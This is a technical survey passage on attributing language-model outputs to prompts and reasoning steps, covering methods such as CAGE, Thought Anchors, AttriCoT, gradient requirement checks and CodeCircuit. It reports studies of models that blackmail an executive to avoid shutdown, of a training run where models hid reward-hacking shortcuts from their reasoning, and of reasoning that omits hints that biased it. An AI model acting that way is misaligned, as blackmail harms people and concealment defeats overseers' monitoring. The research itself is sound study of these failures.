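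The share of answers from memory rose with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest (14 billion parameters). It was 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The four largest models cited a passage for 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about as often as for their other answers, so a missing citation is not a useful sign that an answer came from memory.

The rates depend on the false value. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share was 4.6% when the year changed by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it changed by 120 to 200. A model may fall back on memory because the new date looks wrong, and might have used the unaltered passage. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave both dates and objected to the source.

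Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect which answers came from memory without querying the model again. They used models that check whether a passage supports a claim, but these did no better than chance. They attribute this to the model choosing citations that agree with the answer it remembered. That could explain the result for unaltered passages, but the passages here contradicted the remembered date. A good checker should have detected the contradiction, so the failure also reflects weak checkers.

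Leave-one-out scores did only slightly better than chance. The best signal compared the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without the passages. Given one answer from memory and one from the passages, it ranked them correctly about 79% of the time. But Abbas and colleagues point out that this measures which facts the model had memorized, and a model can still take a memorized fact from the passage.

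A substitution test is informative only if the substitution should change the answer. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) had seven open models justify legal decisions by naming the relevant authority, such as an article of a human rights treaty. The models named the correct one in 67% to 100% of responses. When the researchers kept the facts but asked about an unrelated article or area of law, the models changed their verdict in 30% to 77% of cases. But an unchanged verdict can be correct, because the same facts may violate both articles or neither. The researchers therefore give more weight to cases where the correct verdicts differ.

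In another of their tests, the models had to choose which of five legal rulings a case stood for. Replacing the case's name with "Doe v. Roe" changed the choice at most 22% of the time. But the surrounding text and the five options stayed the same, so a careful lawyer would probably have kept their answer too.

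## Following influence through reasoning steps

A phrase in the prompt can decide an answer and still get a low attribution score, because the model may have used the phrase earlier, while writing a reasoning step. Suppose a prompt asks how many desks in an office are usable and gives two facts:

- Sentence A: "The office has 4 floors with 12 desks each."
- Sentence B: "3 of the desks are broken."

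The model writes "There are 4 × 12 = 48 desks", and then "48 − 3 = 45, so 45 desks are usable." When it writes 45, the 48 is already in its context, so deleting sentence A and leaving the reasoning in place may hardly change the probability of 45. But with 10 desks on each floor instead of 12, the answer would have been 37.

Concluding from A's low score that A didn't matter would be the self-attribution fallacy. Holding the earlier text fixed leaves out indirect influence, as it did with the false name in the company summary. We could score the reasoning and the answer together, but that would mix A's influence on 45 with its influence on every other word.

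### Adding up the paths

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* introduces a method for this problem called Context Attribution via Graph Explanations, or CAGE. (*CAGE* (2026) describes an unrelated method of the same name for generating citations.) The method builds a graph whose nodes are pieces of text, not features inside the model. Arrows run between pieces of the prompt and the response, and each arrow has a weight. The graph has two properties:

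- Causality: arrows only point forward, from earlier text to text that the model generated later.
- Rows that sum to one: the weights of the arrows into each generated piece are never negative, and they add up to 1.

"Causality" here refers only to the order of the text. Whether an arrow reflects a real effect depends on the attribution method that produced its weight.

The procedure for sentences is:

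1. Choose a base method, such as Integrated Gradients or leave-one-out. For each generated sentence, score all the sentences before it, including those in the prompt. These scores form one row of a table.
2. Replace negative scores with zero.
3. Divide each row by its sum.
4. For each path from a prompt sentence to the sentence you want to explain, multiply the weights along the path. Then add up the paths.

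In the office example, let r be the step that calculates 48. These weights are invented:

| | Sentence A | Sentence B | Step r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step r draws | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| The answer draws directly | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| The answer draws through r | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | – |
| Total for the answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |

The two sentences contribute equally. If we looked only at the direct weights of 0.1 and 0.4, A would get 20% of the prompt's credit and B 80%.

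Longer reasoning works the same way. If A is the table of weights (now a matrix, not the sentence) and I is the identity matrix, the table of totals is

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

The first term covers direct arrows, the second paths through one step, the third paths through two steps, and so on. The series ends because no arrow points backwards. The paper's formula for a single sentence, read literally, leaves out paths through two or more steps, so anyone implementing the method should use the matrix version.

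Each generated sentence's totals for the prompt sum to 1. The first sentence can draw only on the prompt, so its totals must sum to 1. Each later sentence draws on the prompt and on earlier sentences whose totals sum to 1, so its totals do too. To explain several sentences at once, the method adds up their totals. Most of the computation goes into the base scores in step 1, and once the table exists, explaining a different part of the response takes very little more.

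### How well it works

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with three to eight billion parameters. They used five base methods, including Integrated Gradients and a version of leave-one-out, and compared each method's direct scores with the path totals calculated from the same method. The three datasets were:

- Math, which contains word problems with the words "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences.
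- MorehopQA, whose questions require several steps, such as finding a film's director and then counting letters in the director's first name.
- Facts, in which the model has to list three of nine claims from Wikipedia.

Attribution coverage on Math is the share of real prompt sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 combinations of model and base method, by 40% on average and up to 134%.

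The paper's abstract describes average gains of up to 40% in faithfulness, but coverage rewards an even spread over the sentences a person would consider necessary. A model may not rely on those sentences equally, so coverage does not measure faithfulness. The cutoffs are also sharp. In the office example, totals of 0.5 and 0.5 give a coverage of 1, while 0.2 and 0.8 give 0 because both fall just outside the range of 0.25 to 0.75.

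Deletion tests are better evidence of faithfulness. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, but by smaller margins. The average improvement was 11% on MorehopQA and Facts and 16% on Math. The gain depended on the base method. For Qwen 3 8B on MorehopQA, the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, fell from 0.305 to 0.230 for the leave-one-out version, but only from 0.395 to 0.361 for Integrated Gradients. Walker and Ewetz did not compare CAGE with surrogate models such as ContextCite, so it may or may not outperform them.

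An analyst who runs such a test should score the reasoning together with the answer. A test that keeps the reasoning in place and scores only the answer misses the influence that sentence A had by making the model write 48, which is the influence the path totals are supposed to add.

### What the normalization discards

Replacing negative scores with zero hides any text that made the output less likely. Suppose a prompt says not to use recursion and the model writes a recursive function anyway. The instruction probably made that function less likely, so the instruction's raw score is negative. CAGE changes that score to zero, the same as an irrelevant sentence's. This removes one of the most useful signals in the table for finding ignored requirements.

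Dividing each row by its sum discards the size of the influence. Raw scores of 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25, and so do raw scores of 30 and 10. A step that the prompt barely affected therefore passes on as much credit as a step that the prompt determined. The prompt's totals sum to 1 even if the model would have given the same answer without the prompt, so they don't measure how much the prompt mattered overall.

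Walker and Ewetz argue that both choices keep the calculation stable. Negative weights can flip signs and cancel each other along a path, and raw scores above 1 can grow rapidly as the method multiplies them. They tested the choices on 100 MorehopQA questions with Qwen 3 8B, using the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. With leave-one-out scores, the area was 0.186 for the full method and 0.212 without dividing by the row sums. But when they combined attention with Integrated Gradients, leaving out the division slightly improved the result, from 0.351 to 0.346, so their claim that relaxing either rule consistently makes the results worse isn't quite true. An analyst can use the normalized table for the path calculation and keep the raw one to look for negative scores.

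Multiplying weights also assumes that a later sentence uses all parts of a step in the same proportions. Suppose a step reads "The string needs six characters, and I'll call the function `generate`." The code `range(6)` depends only on the first half, but CAGE passes credit to the parts of the prompt behind both halves. Shorter units reduce the problem but make the table much larger.

Adding up all paths may also favor text near the beginning, because early text can reach the answer by more routes. *RIFT* (2026) found this bias in several methods that combine a model's attention weights over all paths, including attention rollout, which Walker and Ewetz cite as a precedent for their normalization. A score based on the path of least resistance predicted measured influence better, with an average rank correlation 0.23 to 0.88 higher than the methods it was compared with. CAGE could have the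 same bias, even though its weights don't have to come from attention. Comparing its ranking with one that puts earlier sentences first would be a useful check.

### Regenerating the reasoning from each sentence

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and it often runs to more than a hundred sentences. Instead of calculating a sentence's influence from a table, an analyst can prevent the model from using the sentence and see whether the answer changes. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this as follows:

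1. Cut off the reasoning just before the sentence and have the model continue from there 100 times.
2. Discard continuations that begin with a sentence of similar meaning.
3. Cut off the reasoning just after the original sentence and continue 100 times.
4. Compare how often each final answer occurs in the two sets.

They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two sets have the same distribution of answers. If pᵢ is the share of answer i without the sentence and qᵢ is its share with the sentence, the divergence is

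Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

For example, suppose 40% of responses give the correct answer without the sentence and 80% do with it, and all other responses give the same wrong answer. The divergence is then 0.4 log(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38 with natural logarithms.

Unlike a deletion test with fixed text, this method includes indirect influence, because the model rewrites everything after the tested sentence. It also takes far more computation. The average chain of thought in the study had 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Testing every sentence takes about 14,400 continuations, even if the continuations that keep one sentence are reused as the ones that leave out the next. If the average continuation is half as long as the original, explaining one answer takes about 30 million tokens.

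Bogdan and colleagues studied a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1, using one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten hard math problems. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step influenced the answer more than sentences that carried out calculations. One problem asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model began by multiplying five digits by four, which gave 20. Its expected accuracy rose sharply at the 13th sentence, where it decided to convert the number to decimal first. This eventually led to the correct answer of 19.

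A simpler test, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer immediately, missed this turning point. It also ranked calculations as the most influential type of sentence overall. Once the model decides to convert the number, it will probably reach the right answer, but it can't give that answer until it has done the arithmetic. The study is small and limited to math.

Bogdan and colleagues also tried a method that requires less computation. They kept the text fixed, blocked the model's attention to one sentence, and measured how its predictions changed for each later sentence. The results correlated only weakly with those from regenerating the text (0.20 on average, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart). They consider this correlation substantial because blocking attention measures only direct influence, while regeneration also includes indirect influence and random noise. But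 it is too low for one method to replace the other.

### When a deleted step comes back

When a step is removed from a model's reasoning, the model may write it again a few sentences later. The answer then stays the same, and the step looks unimportant. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept intervening until the step's content no longer came back, and measured its influence only in continuations where that content was completely absent.

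One test of this method used a scenario in which a model reads company emails and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models blackmail the executive, and their reasoning sometimes includes sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." In four reasoning models, such sentences disappeared after about one to four interventions, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision (a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail had more influence. Without the correction for returning content, all types of sentences seemed about equally important.

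A stated reason can therefore have little to do with a decision. However, Macar and colleagues stress that this null result concerns sentences. A tendency toward self-preservation might still affect the model without depending on any particular sentence.

They also found that editing the reasoning by hand can understate its influence. Handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns had little effect on the rate of blackmail. They then had the model generate many possible sentences at the same point and chose those with the intended meaning. These sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The model often ignored or quickly overrode handwritten sentences that didn't fit its train of thought. The reasoning may therefore still influence the model's output even when an inserted sentence changes nothing.

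### Scoring every pair of steps

Regenerating text takes too much compute for routine use. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) describes AttriCoT, which measures how each step affects every later step without generating any text. AttriCoT removes one sentence at a time from the prompt and the reasoning, runs a forward pass on the remaining text, and records the average log-probability of the tokens in each later sentence. It then fits a linear model to the changes in these averages. A five-sentence prompt and a 144-sentence chain of thought require 150 forward passes, including one on the original text.

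Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models and five datasets of math, science, general knowledge and logic problems. In deletion tests, it beat the attention-blocking method from *Thought Anchors* in 19 of 20 model and dataset combinations. Some of this advantage comes from the test itself, which measures the same thing as AttriCoT's scores. Removing pairs of sentences as well doubled the number of forward passes but improved the results only slightly.

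They also asked language models to rank the steps by importance, including the model that had written the reasoning and a much larger one with 120 billion parameters. These rankings were a poor substitute for measuring the steps' influence. On grade-school math problems, the best of them scored 43% to 71% as high as AttriCoT, depending on which model had written the reasoning.

AttriCoT removes one sentence at a time by default, so it underestimates the influence of repeated information. This matters more for reasoning than for most prompts, because models often restate the question and check their results. AttriCoT also keeps the remaining text fixed, so its table shows direct influence. CAGE's path calculation could use this table as input, although the analyst would still have to decide how to handle negative scores.

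The prompt's influence was high at first, declined as the reasoning developed, and then rose again, usually peaking between 50% and 80% of the way through the response. Wei and colleagues suggest that it rose again because the models were checking a possible answer against the question, but they have yet to confirm this. The late peak is a reason not to assume that the prompt's influence always fades as the text grows, the pattern Cho and colleagues found in short answers.

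These measured links often differ from the ones a reader would draw. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) compared the attention-blocking scores with links based on what the sentences say, such as the link between a conclusion and the premise it cites. In competition math solutions by the model QwQ-32B, the scores predicted these links better than chance, but not significantly better than choosing the nearest sentences. Either the measurements are imprecise or the text doesn't show which steps the model used, and the comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a "therefore" in the reasoning is weak evidence that the model derived one sentence from the other.

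### The reasoning text as an explanation

A model's reasoning can misrepresent how it reached its answer, though people often read it as an accurate account. Wei and colleagues cite earlier tests in which models received incorrect hints and wrote elaborate but false justifications for the answers. They also cite evidence that reasoning may be more faithful on harder tasks. That is plausible, since a model that can't solve a problem in one step has to write down intermediate results and use them.

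Macar and colleagues studied what happens when a model follows a hint but doesn't mention it. They gave the same distilled DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the model choose the hinted answer at least ten percentage points more often. For each question, they chose a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor.

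They then pasted the beginning of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue it 100 times. As they pasted more of the reasoning, the model gave the hinted answer more often, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider, and no single sentence contained the false step. The word "Wait", which often signals that a model is rethinking something, appeared 30% less often with a hint.

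The written reasoning influenced the answer but left out the hint that had slanted that reasoning. Macar and colleagues selected cases in which the hint worked and went unmentioned, so the experiment doesn't show how common such omissions are.

A similar pattern appeared when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants. The résumés differed only in the applicants' names, which suggested different genders and ethnicities. Models almost never mention these attributes as reasons, but the names affected which other considerations came up, such as whether the applicant was overqualified. In a comparison of Black women and White men, the choice of considerations accounted for an average of 77.5% of the names' effect on the decision. This estimate comes from a regression on only eight prompts and was statistically significant for five of them. A reviewer who reads one of these explanations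 sees relevant reasons, many of which did affect the decision, but cannot tell that a different name would have led to different reasons.

### When training penalizes the reasoning

Training can make reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. A shortcut means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that only works for the test cases. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

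*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to how often the reasoning used terms related to shortcuts. Solution features associated with shortcuts increased by 26%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was disappearing when it was probably getting worse. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, the terms stayed about as frequent, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. This was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

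Even at the end of the run, the model mentioned about 64% of its shortcuts in its reasoning, so reading it would still have caught many of them. A mention of a shortcut is a good reason to inspect the code, but finding no mention is much weaker evidence that the model didn't take one, especially if the reader doesn't know whether training penalized mentioning them.

The same caution applies to reasoning about requirements. Suppose the model wrote "It needs at least one number, so I'll add digits to the pool" before writing the string function. The phrase from the prompt very likely influenced that sentence. But the model might have included `string.digits` anyway, and the function still doesn't guarantee a digit. If the reasoning never mentions numbers, the phrase may still have affected the code, as the professor's hint affected the answers.

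Pasting the reasoning into a different prompt, as Macar and colleagues did, can help separate these possibilities. The analyst generates the function many times under three conditions and counts how often the pool includes digits (the rates are invented):

| Prompt | Reasoning | Pool includes digits |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Original | 95% |
| Without the phrase about numbers | Original | 90% |
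| Without the phrase about numbers | Newly generated | 60% |

With these results, the phrase's direct influence would account for 5 percentage points and its influence through the reasoning for another 30. The model would include digits 60% of the time without either influence. The test requires a model that lets the analyst supply the beginning of its reasoning. The analyst should use several original chains of thought, because a single one may be unusual.

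## Signals inside the model that a requirement was missed

Deleting text and regenerating reasoning both require many runs of the model. It would be more convenient if the model's internal calculations showed which requirement a program would miss while the model was still writing it. Researchers have looked for such a signal in gradients and attention weights, and more recently in the model's internal states.

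### Gradients for each requirement

North and colleagues, who provided the example of the string function, presented an early attempt at a requirements engineering conference in June 2024. They compare it to watching a programmer who has two pages of requirements but reads only the first. Anyone watching would doubt that the code meets the requirements on the second page, even without testing it. The method has six steps:

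1. Split the prompt into short segments, each containing one requirement.
2. Have the model write the program.
3. For every token the model writes, calculate the gradient of the output with respect to each prompt token's embedding. The magnitude of this gradient is a single number for each pair of prompt token and output token.
4. Pool these numbers into one score per requirement.
5. Pick the requirement with the lowest score as the one the model most likely ignored.
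6. Ask the model to rewrite the program with the same requirements, paying close attention to that one.

For the string function, step 5 picked "at least one number", and CodeLlama's second version checked for a digit before returning the string.

Step 3 uses SmoothGrad, which adds a little random noise to several copies of the input and averages their gradients. Averaging helps because the gradient at a single point can be erratic. Unlike Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad samples only near the real input, so it can still miss an influence that has leveled off there.

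Step 4 starts from a table with one row for each prompt token and one column for each output token. North and colleagues first keep only the largest number in each row. This makes sense if a requirement affects just one line of the program, but it discards which line, the information a trace link is meant to hold. They then tried four ways to combine the values for a requirement's tokens: the average, the maximum, and both again after removing outliers. They removed outliers because commas and line breaks sometimes had very high gradients.

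Using the average or the maximum of the token values can change which requirement the method picks as missed. Suppose the three tokens of "six characters long" have values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, and the four tokens of "at least one number" have 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 (invented numbers). The method picks the requirement with the lower score. With the average, that is the requirement about numbers (0.275 against 0.4), and with the maximum, it is the one about length (0.5 against 0.7). The maximum also tends to be higher for long requirements, because they have more tokens that could score high, so short requirements may look ignored more often.

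### What the rewrites achieved

North and colleagues tested the method on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with tests. As a control, they also picked a requirement at random and asked for the same kind of rewrite. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

| Model | First program | Maximum | Average | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardCoder 1B | 3.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
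| WizardCoder 3B | 13.4 | 15.9 | 15.2 | 14.0 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 42.7 | 43.9 | 42.7 | 39.6 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 43.3 | 43.9 | 43.9 | 43.3 |

Maximum pooling improved the results of all four models and never did worse than random choice. But its largest lead over random choice, 4.3 percentage points, is a difference of seven problems, since each problem counts for 0.6 points.

That lead came entirely from breaking fewer correct programs. Across the four models, rewriting with maximum pooling fixed 24 programs and broke 13 that had been correct, while random choice fixed 27 and broke 29. Gradients were therefore no better than chance at picking a requirement that led to a repair. Their lead can't come from finding unmet requirements, because a correct program has none.

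One of the broken programs, written by CodeLlama or WizardCoder, had to add up whichever of the first k elements of a list met a size condition. The first version started from zero and added the elements that qualified. The method then prompted the model to focus on the phrase "from the first k elements of arr", which the program already followed. The new version started from the sum of all k elements and then added the qualifying ones again. For the list [5, 200] with k = 2 and a limit of 100, the total should be 5, but the new version would start at 205 and end at 210.

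Testing the first program and rewriting it only if it fails avoids this kind of damage. It also removes the advantage of gradients:

| Model | Maximum, failed programs only | Random choice, failed programs only |
|---|---|---|
| WizardCoder 1B | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| WizardCoder 3B | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 47.0 | 47.6 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 45.7 | 43.3 |

Random choice matched or beat maximum pooling on three of the four models. The exception, CodeLlama 13B, may be a mistake in the paper, which elsewhere counts four fixes for random choice on that model. Four fixes would bring its pass rate to 45.7, the same as maximum pooling. Some of the paper's other pass rates also disagree with its counts, but the conclusion is the same with either set of figures.

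North and colleagues tested whether a low gradient goes with an unmet requirement only indirectly, by measuring whether the rewritten programs passed more tests. Asking a model to try again can help no matter what the request emphasizes. A direct experiment would need a separate test for each requirement, like the hidden tests that Haing and colleagues wrote. Researchers could then measure how often the lowest-scoring requirement was the unmet one, compared with one time in three for a random guess among three requirements.

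The method also picks a requirement even when the program meets all of them. North and colleagues suggest a threshold below which a requirement counts as ignored. Until someone finds a threshold that works, the lowest score only shows where a reviewer might look first.

### Comparing models' attention with programmers'

A low score would be more informative if models wrote correct code by relying on the words that programmers consider important. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*, tested whether they do, using 1,138 Python tasks from HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of short problems. Two programmers marked the words they considered essential to each task, and a third checked a sample. They marked an average of seven words per description, out of about 30.

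The paper uses "attention" for any measure of how much a prompt word matters to the model. It compares twelve measures, of which six are based on attention weights, four on gradients, and two on changes to the prompt. One of the prompt-change measures, BERT masking, replaces a word with a likely alternative from BERT, a small language model. The model under study then writes a new program, and the word scores high if its text differs a lot from the original program's.

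Kou and colleagues compared each model's 5, 10 or 20 highest-scoring words with the marked words. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With BERT masking, alpha was between 0.04 and 0.29 for all six models.

Agreement with programmers is not a sign of skill. GPT-4 was by far the best of the six models at programming and had the lowest agreement. Kou and colleagues suggest that very large models may have developed their own way of interpreting prompts. But by SHAP, the other measure that changes the prompt, GPT-4's agreement was about the same as the other models' or slightly higher. CodeParrot had the highest alpha for any model and measure, 0.48, but solved only 3.6% of the tasks.

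They also examined 211 incorrect programs by hand to see whether the scores could explain the errors. They found an explanation for 57 of them, or 27%:

| Explanation | Programs |
|---|---|
| Low score for a condition | 6 |
| Low score for a descriptive word, such as "largest" | 13 |
| Low score for an operation, such as "count" | 6 |
| Low score for a data type | 7 |
| High score for the right word, but wrong code for it | 25 |

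In one case, the task was to match an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s. The phrase "followed by zero or more" contained none of the highest-scoring words, and the model's program required at least one "b". In another, the task was to find the nth Bell number, a quantity from combinatorics. "Bell" was among the highest-scoring words, but the model wrote a function that computes factorials.

The Bell number case belongs to the largest group, in which the model used the right word but misinterpreted it. A search for low scores would miss those errors. Only 32 of the 211 incorrect programs, or 15%, had a low score on the relevant phrase.

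Kou and colleagues didn't examine correct programs in the same way, so even these 32 cases may be coincidences. GPT-4's ten highest-scoring words under BERT masking missed 38% of the words that programmers had marked as important, yet GPT-4 solved 67% of the tasks, so important words must have scored low for many correct programs too.

The signal also seems to be weaker in better models. The scores explained 54 of 172 errors by CodeGen, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, but only 3 of 39 by GPT-4. Today's models are far stronger than GPT-4 was, so reviewers who use them can expect even less from this kind of analysis.

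### Prompt influence as the code grows

A requirement might also lose its influence because the program is long. Tian and Zhang (2024), in *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*, measured how much of the last layer's attention went to the prompt while five models wrote code. The share fell as the programs grew, and a gradient-based measure gave a similar result. They call this attention dilution and consider it an important cause of errors.

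Some decline in the prompt's share of attention is unavoidable, because attention weights always add up to 1 and are spread over more tokens as the model writes code. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 100-token prompt would get half of it after 100 tokens of code and a fifth after 400. A falling share therefore doesn't prove that the model has stopped taking the prompt into account.

Tian and Zhang also found that incorrect programs were longer than correct ones, even among problems of the same difficulty. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, the average length was 784 for incorrect programs and 400 for correct ones. Dilution could explain this, but a longer program also has more places for a mistake, and a model that doesn't know how to solve a problem may write more.

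Better evidence comes from their remedy, which strengthens the prompt's influence and measures whether the code improves. At every step, the method calculates the logits for the next token twice: once with the complete prompt, and once with the chosen part of the prompt, called the anchored text, replaced by meaningless mask tokens. It then combines the two:

new logits = ω × (logits with the full prompt) + (1 − ω) × (logits with the masked prompt)

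The anchoring strength is ω. At ω = 1 nothing changes, and at ω = 0 the model writes as if the anchored text weren't there. Values above 1 exaggerate the text's effect. The formula comes from treating the logits as linear in ω, drawing a line through the measured values at 0 and 1, and extending it beyond 1.

Suppose the model is about to write either `string.digits` or a closing bracket, with these invented logits:

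| | `string.digits` | Closing bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| "At least one number" masked | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Combined with ω = 1.25 | 2.25 | 2.15 |

With the full prompt, the bracket is slightly more likely than `string.digits`. The phrase raises the logit of `string.digits` by 1.0 and lowers the bracket's by 0.2. Increasing both effects by a quarter puts `string.digits` ahead. The differences between the first two rows are leave-one-out scores for the phrase, calculated with the code written so far held fixed. An analyst could record these scores as an attribution for every token while the model writes.

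Tian and Zhang, who presented the work at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, report gains of up to 12.9 percentage points. In that experiment, anchoring switched on only after the model's first program had failed a test, so it couldn't damage correct programs. They also tested it on every task, as someone without tests would have to use it. The table gives the percentage of HumanEval problems solved:

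| Model | Without anchoring | Anchoring on every task | Anchoring after a failed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | 15.3 | 18.3 | 20.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 66.4 | 69.5 | 70.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 75.6 | 83.2 | 88.5 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 33.6 | 40.5 | 44.0 |
| StarCoder2 | 67.7 | 72.1 | 75.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 81.7 | 84.7 | 86.2 |

The average gain across all tasks was 4.7 points, a more realistic estimate of what someone without tests would gain. On BigCodeBench, whose problems are harder, the gain was at most 1.8 points. The difference between the last two columns is the share of problems on which anchoring broke a correct program, about 5% for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B.

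Anchoring helped long prompts most, with an average gain of 11.7 points for the longest third of HumanEval prompts and 1.1 for the shortest third. This suggests that models underuse long prompts. Tian and Zhang also see it as confirmation that the method counteracts dilution, but the dilution they measured comes from the length of the code. If attention were spread evenly, a longer prompt would get a larger share of it.

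The strength needs tuning. A value tuned for one model slightly lowered the other models' average HumanEval results, but Tian and Zhang found that a fixed value of about 1.28 improved results across models.

The method also doesn't identify which requirement needs strengthening. Anchoring the whole plain-language description raised the HumanEval pass rate by 5.5 points on average, while anchoring only the words that programmers in Kou and colleagues' study had marked raised it by 3.7. A possible explanation is that a narrow selection distracts the model at steps where it needs other words.

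### When more attention goes with failure

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, found that failed answers showed more attention to the requirements than successful ones. This suggests that missed requirements don't come mainly from too little attention. They took tasks that a model had solved and described five properties of its answer, such as its length or method. They then added these descriptions to the prompt as constraints and asked again. The model's first answer had already met all five constraints, so adding them should not have made the task harder.

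Many models nevertheless failed tasks they had solved before. Of the programming tasks each had previously solved, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 92.6%, but GPT-4.1-mini solved only 50.8%. Qi and colleagues found that attention to the constraints was higher in failed answers than in successful ones. This fits the damage that North and colleagues saw when they told a model to focus on a requirement it had already met. A reviewer therefore can't take a high attention score as a sign that the answer is correct.

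Attention may give no sign of whether a model followed a prohibition. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compared cases where a model followed an instruction not to use a certain word with cases where it used the word anyway. Where the pull toward the word was strongest, "do not" received 0.6% of the attention whether or not the model followed the instruction. The forbidden word received 1.2% when the model followed it and 1.1% when it didn't. Attention weights show which tokens a layer draws information from, but not what later calculations do with that information.

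Dilution may still matter over longer stretches of text. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that models increasingly broke prohibitions as a session went on but kept following instructions to include something. Each time a model includes a required phrase, it adds a fresh example to its own context, while leaving something out adds no such reminder. The paper names dilution as the main cause of the decline. Whatever the cause, a reviewer can use the result by checking prohibitions first in code from the end of a long session.

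### Predicting wrong lines from internal features

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, don't score the prompt. They try to predict from a model's internal calculations whether each line of code is correct, without running it. The procedure is:

1. Replace part of each layer with a transcoder, a network that imitates that part using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Single features are often easier to interpret than the model's original neurons.
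2. For each line, build an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the possible next tokens, and error terms for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. Its arrows show how much each node contributes to later ones.
3. Remove the nodes with little influence on the output.
4. Describe the remaining graph with a list of numbers, such as how many features and arrows it has, how much influence passes through error terms, and how short the path is from the prompt to the output.
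5. Train a classifier based on decision trees to predict from these numbers whether the line is correct.

The CodeCircuit experiments used Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, to solve MBPP problems in three programming languages. The table compares CodeCircuit with the best of eight simpler methods, most of which use the model's output probabilities. AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong line as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 50.

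| | Python | Java | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 1,447 | 3,126 | 3,423 |
| Share of lines that are wrong | 18.4% | 38.3% | 33.2% |
| AUROC, best simpler method | 51.4 | 57.5 | 59.1 |
| AUROC, CodeCircuit | 79.9 | 68.1 | 72.2 |
| Correct lines flagged when catching 95% of wrong ones | 77.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |

CodeCircuit is clearly better than the simpler methods, but it is far from replacing a review. As the last row shows, a reviewer who used it to catch 95% of the wrong Python lines would also have to inspect 78% of the correct ones.

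The labels could also allow a classifier to do fairly well just by estimating how far down the program a line is. GPT-4o judged the lines, and its instructions said that once a line violated the task, every later line counted as wrong too. Lines near the end are therefore more likely to be labeled wrong, whatever they contain. The text before them is also longer, which could change the size and shape of the graph. He and colleagues don't compare their classifier with one that uses only the line's position. They report that the AUROC for Python rose from about 80 to nearly 92 for longer programs. They see this as a sign that longer code provides richer internal signals, but the same rise would be expected if the classifier relied heavily on position.

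The classifier also depends heavily on the programming language. When He and colleagues trained it on Java and tested it on Python, the AUROC fell from 79.9 to 55.4, close to the 50 expected from guessing. They still describe the signals as universal because the classifier outperformed the simpler methods.

In one case, CodeCircuit also corrected an error instead of only predicting it. Gemma had written a binary search that updated its upper limit with `high = mid`, which can make the program loop forever. CodeCircuit flagged the line, and the graph pointed to a single feature. With that feature set to zero, the model generated the code again and wrote `high = mid - 1`, which is correct. This shows that the feature influenced the mistake, but one example doesn't show how often such a repair works or what else it breaks.

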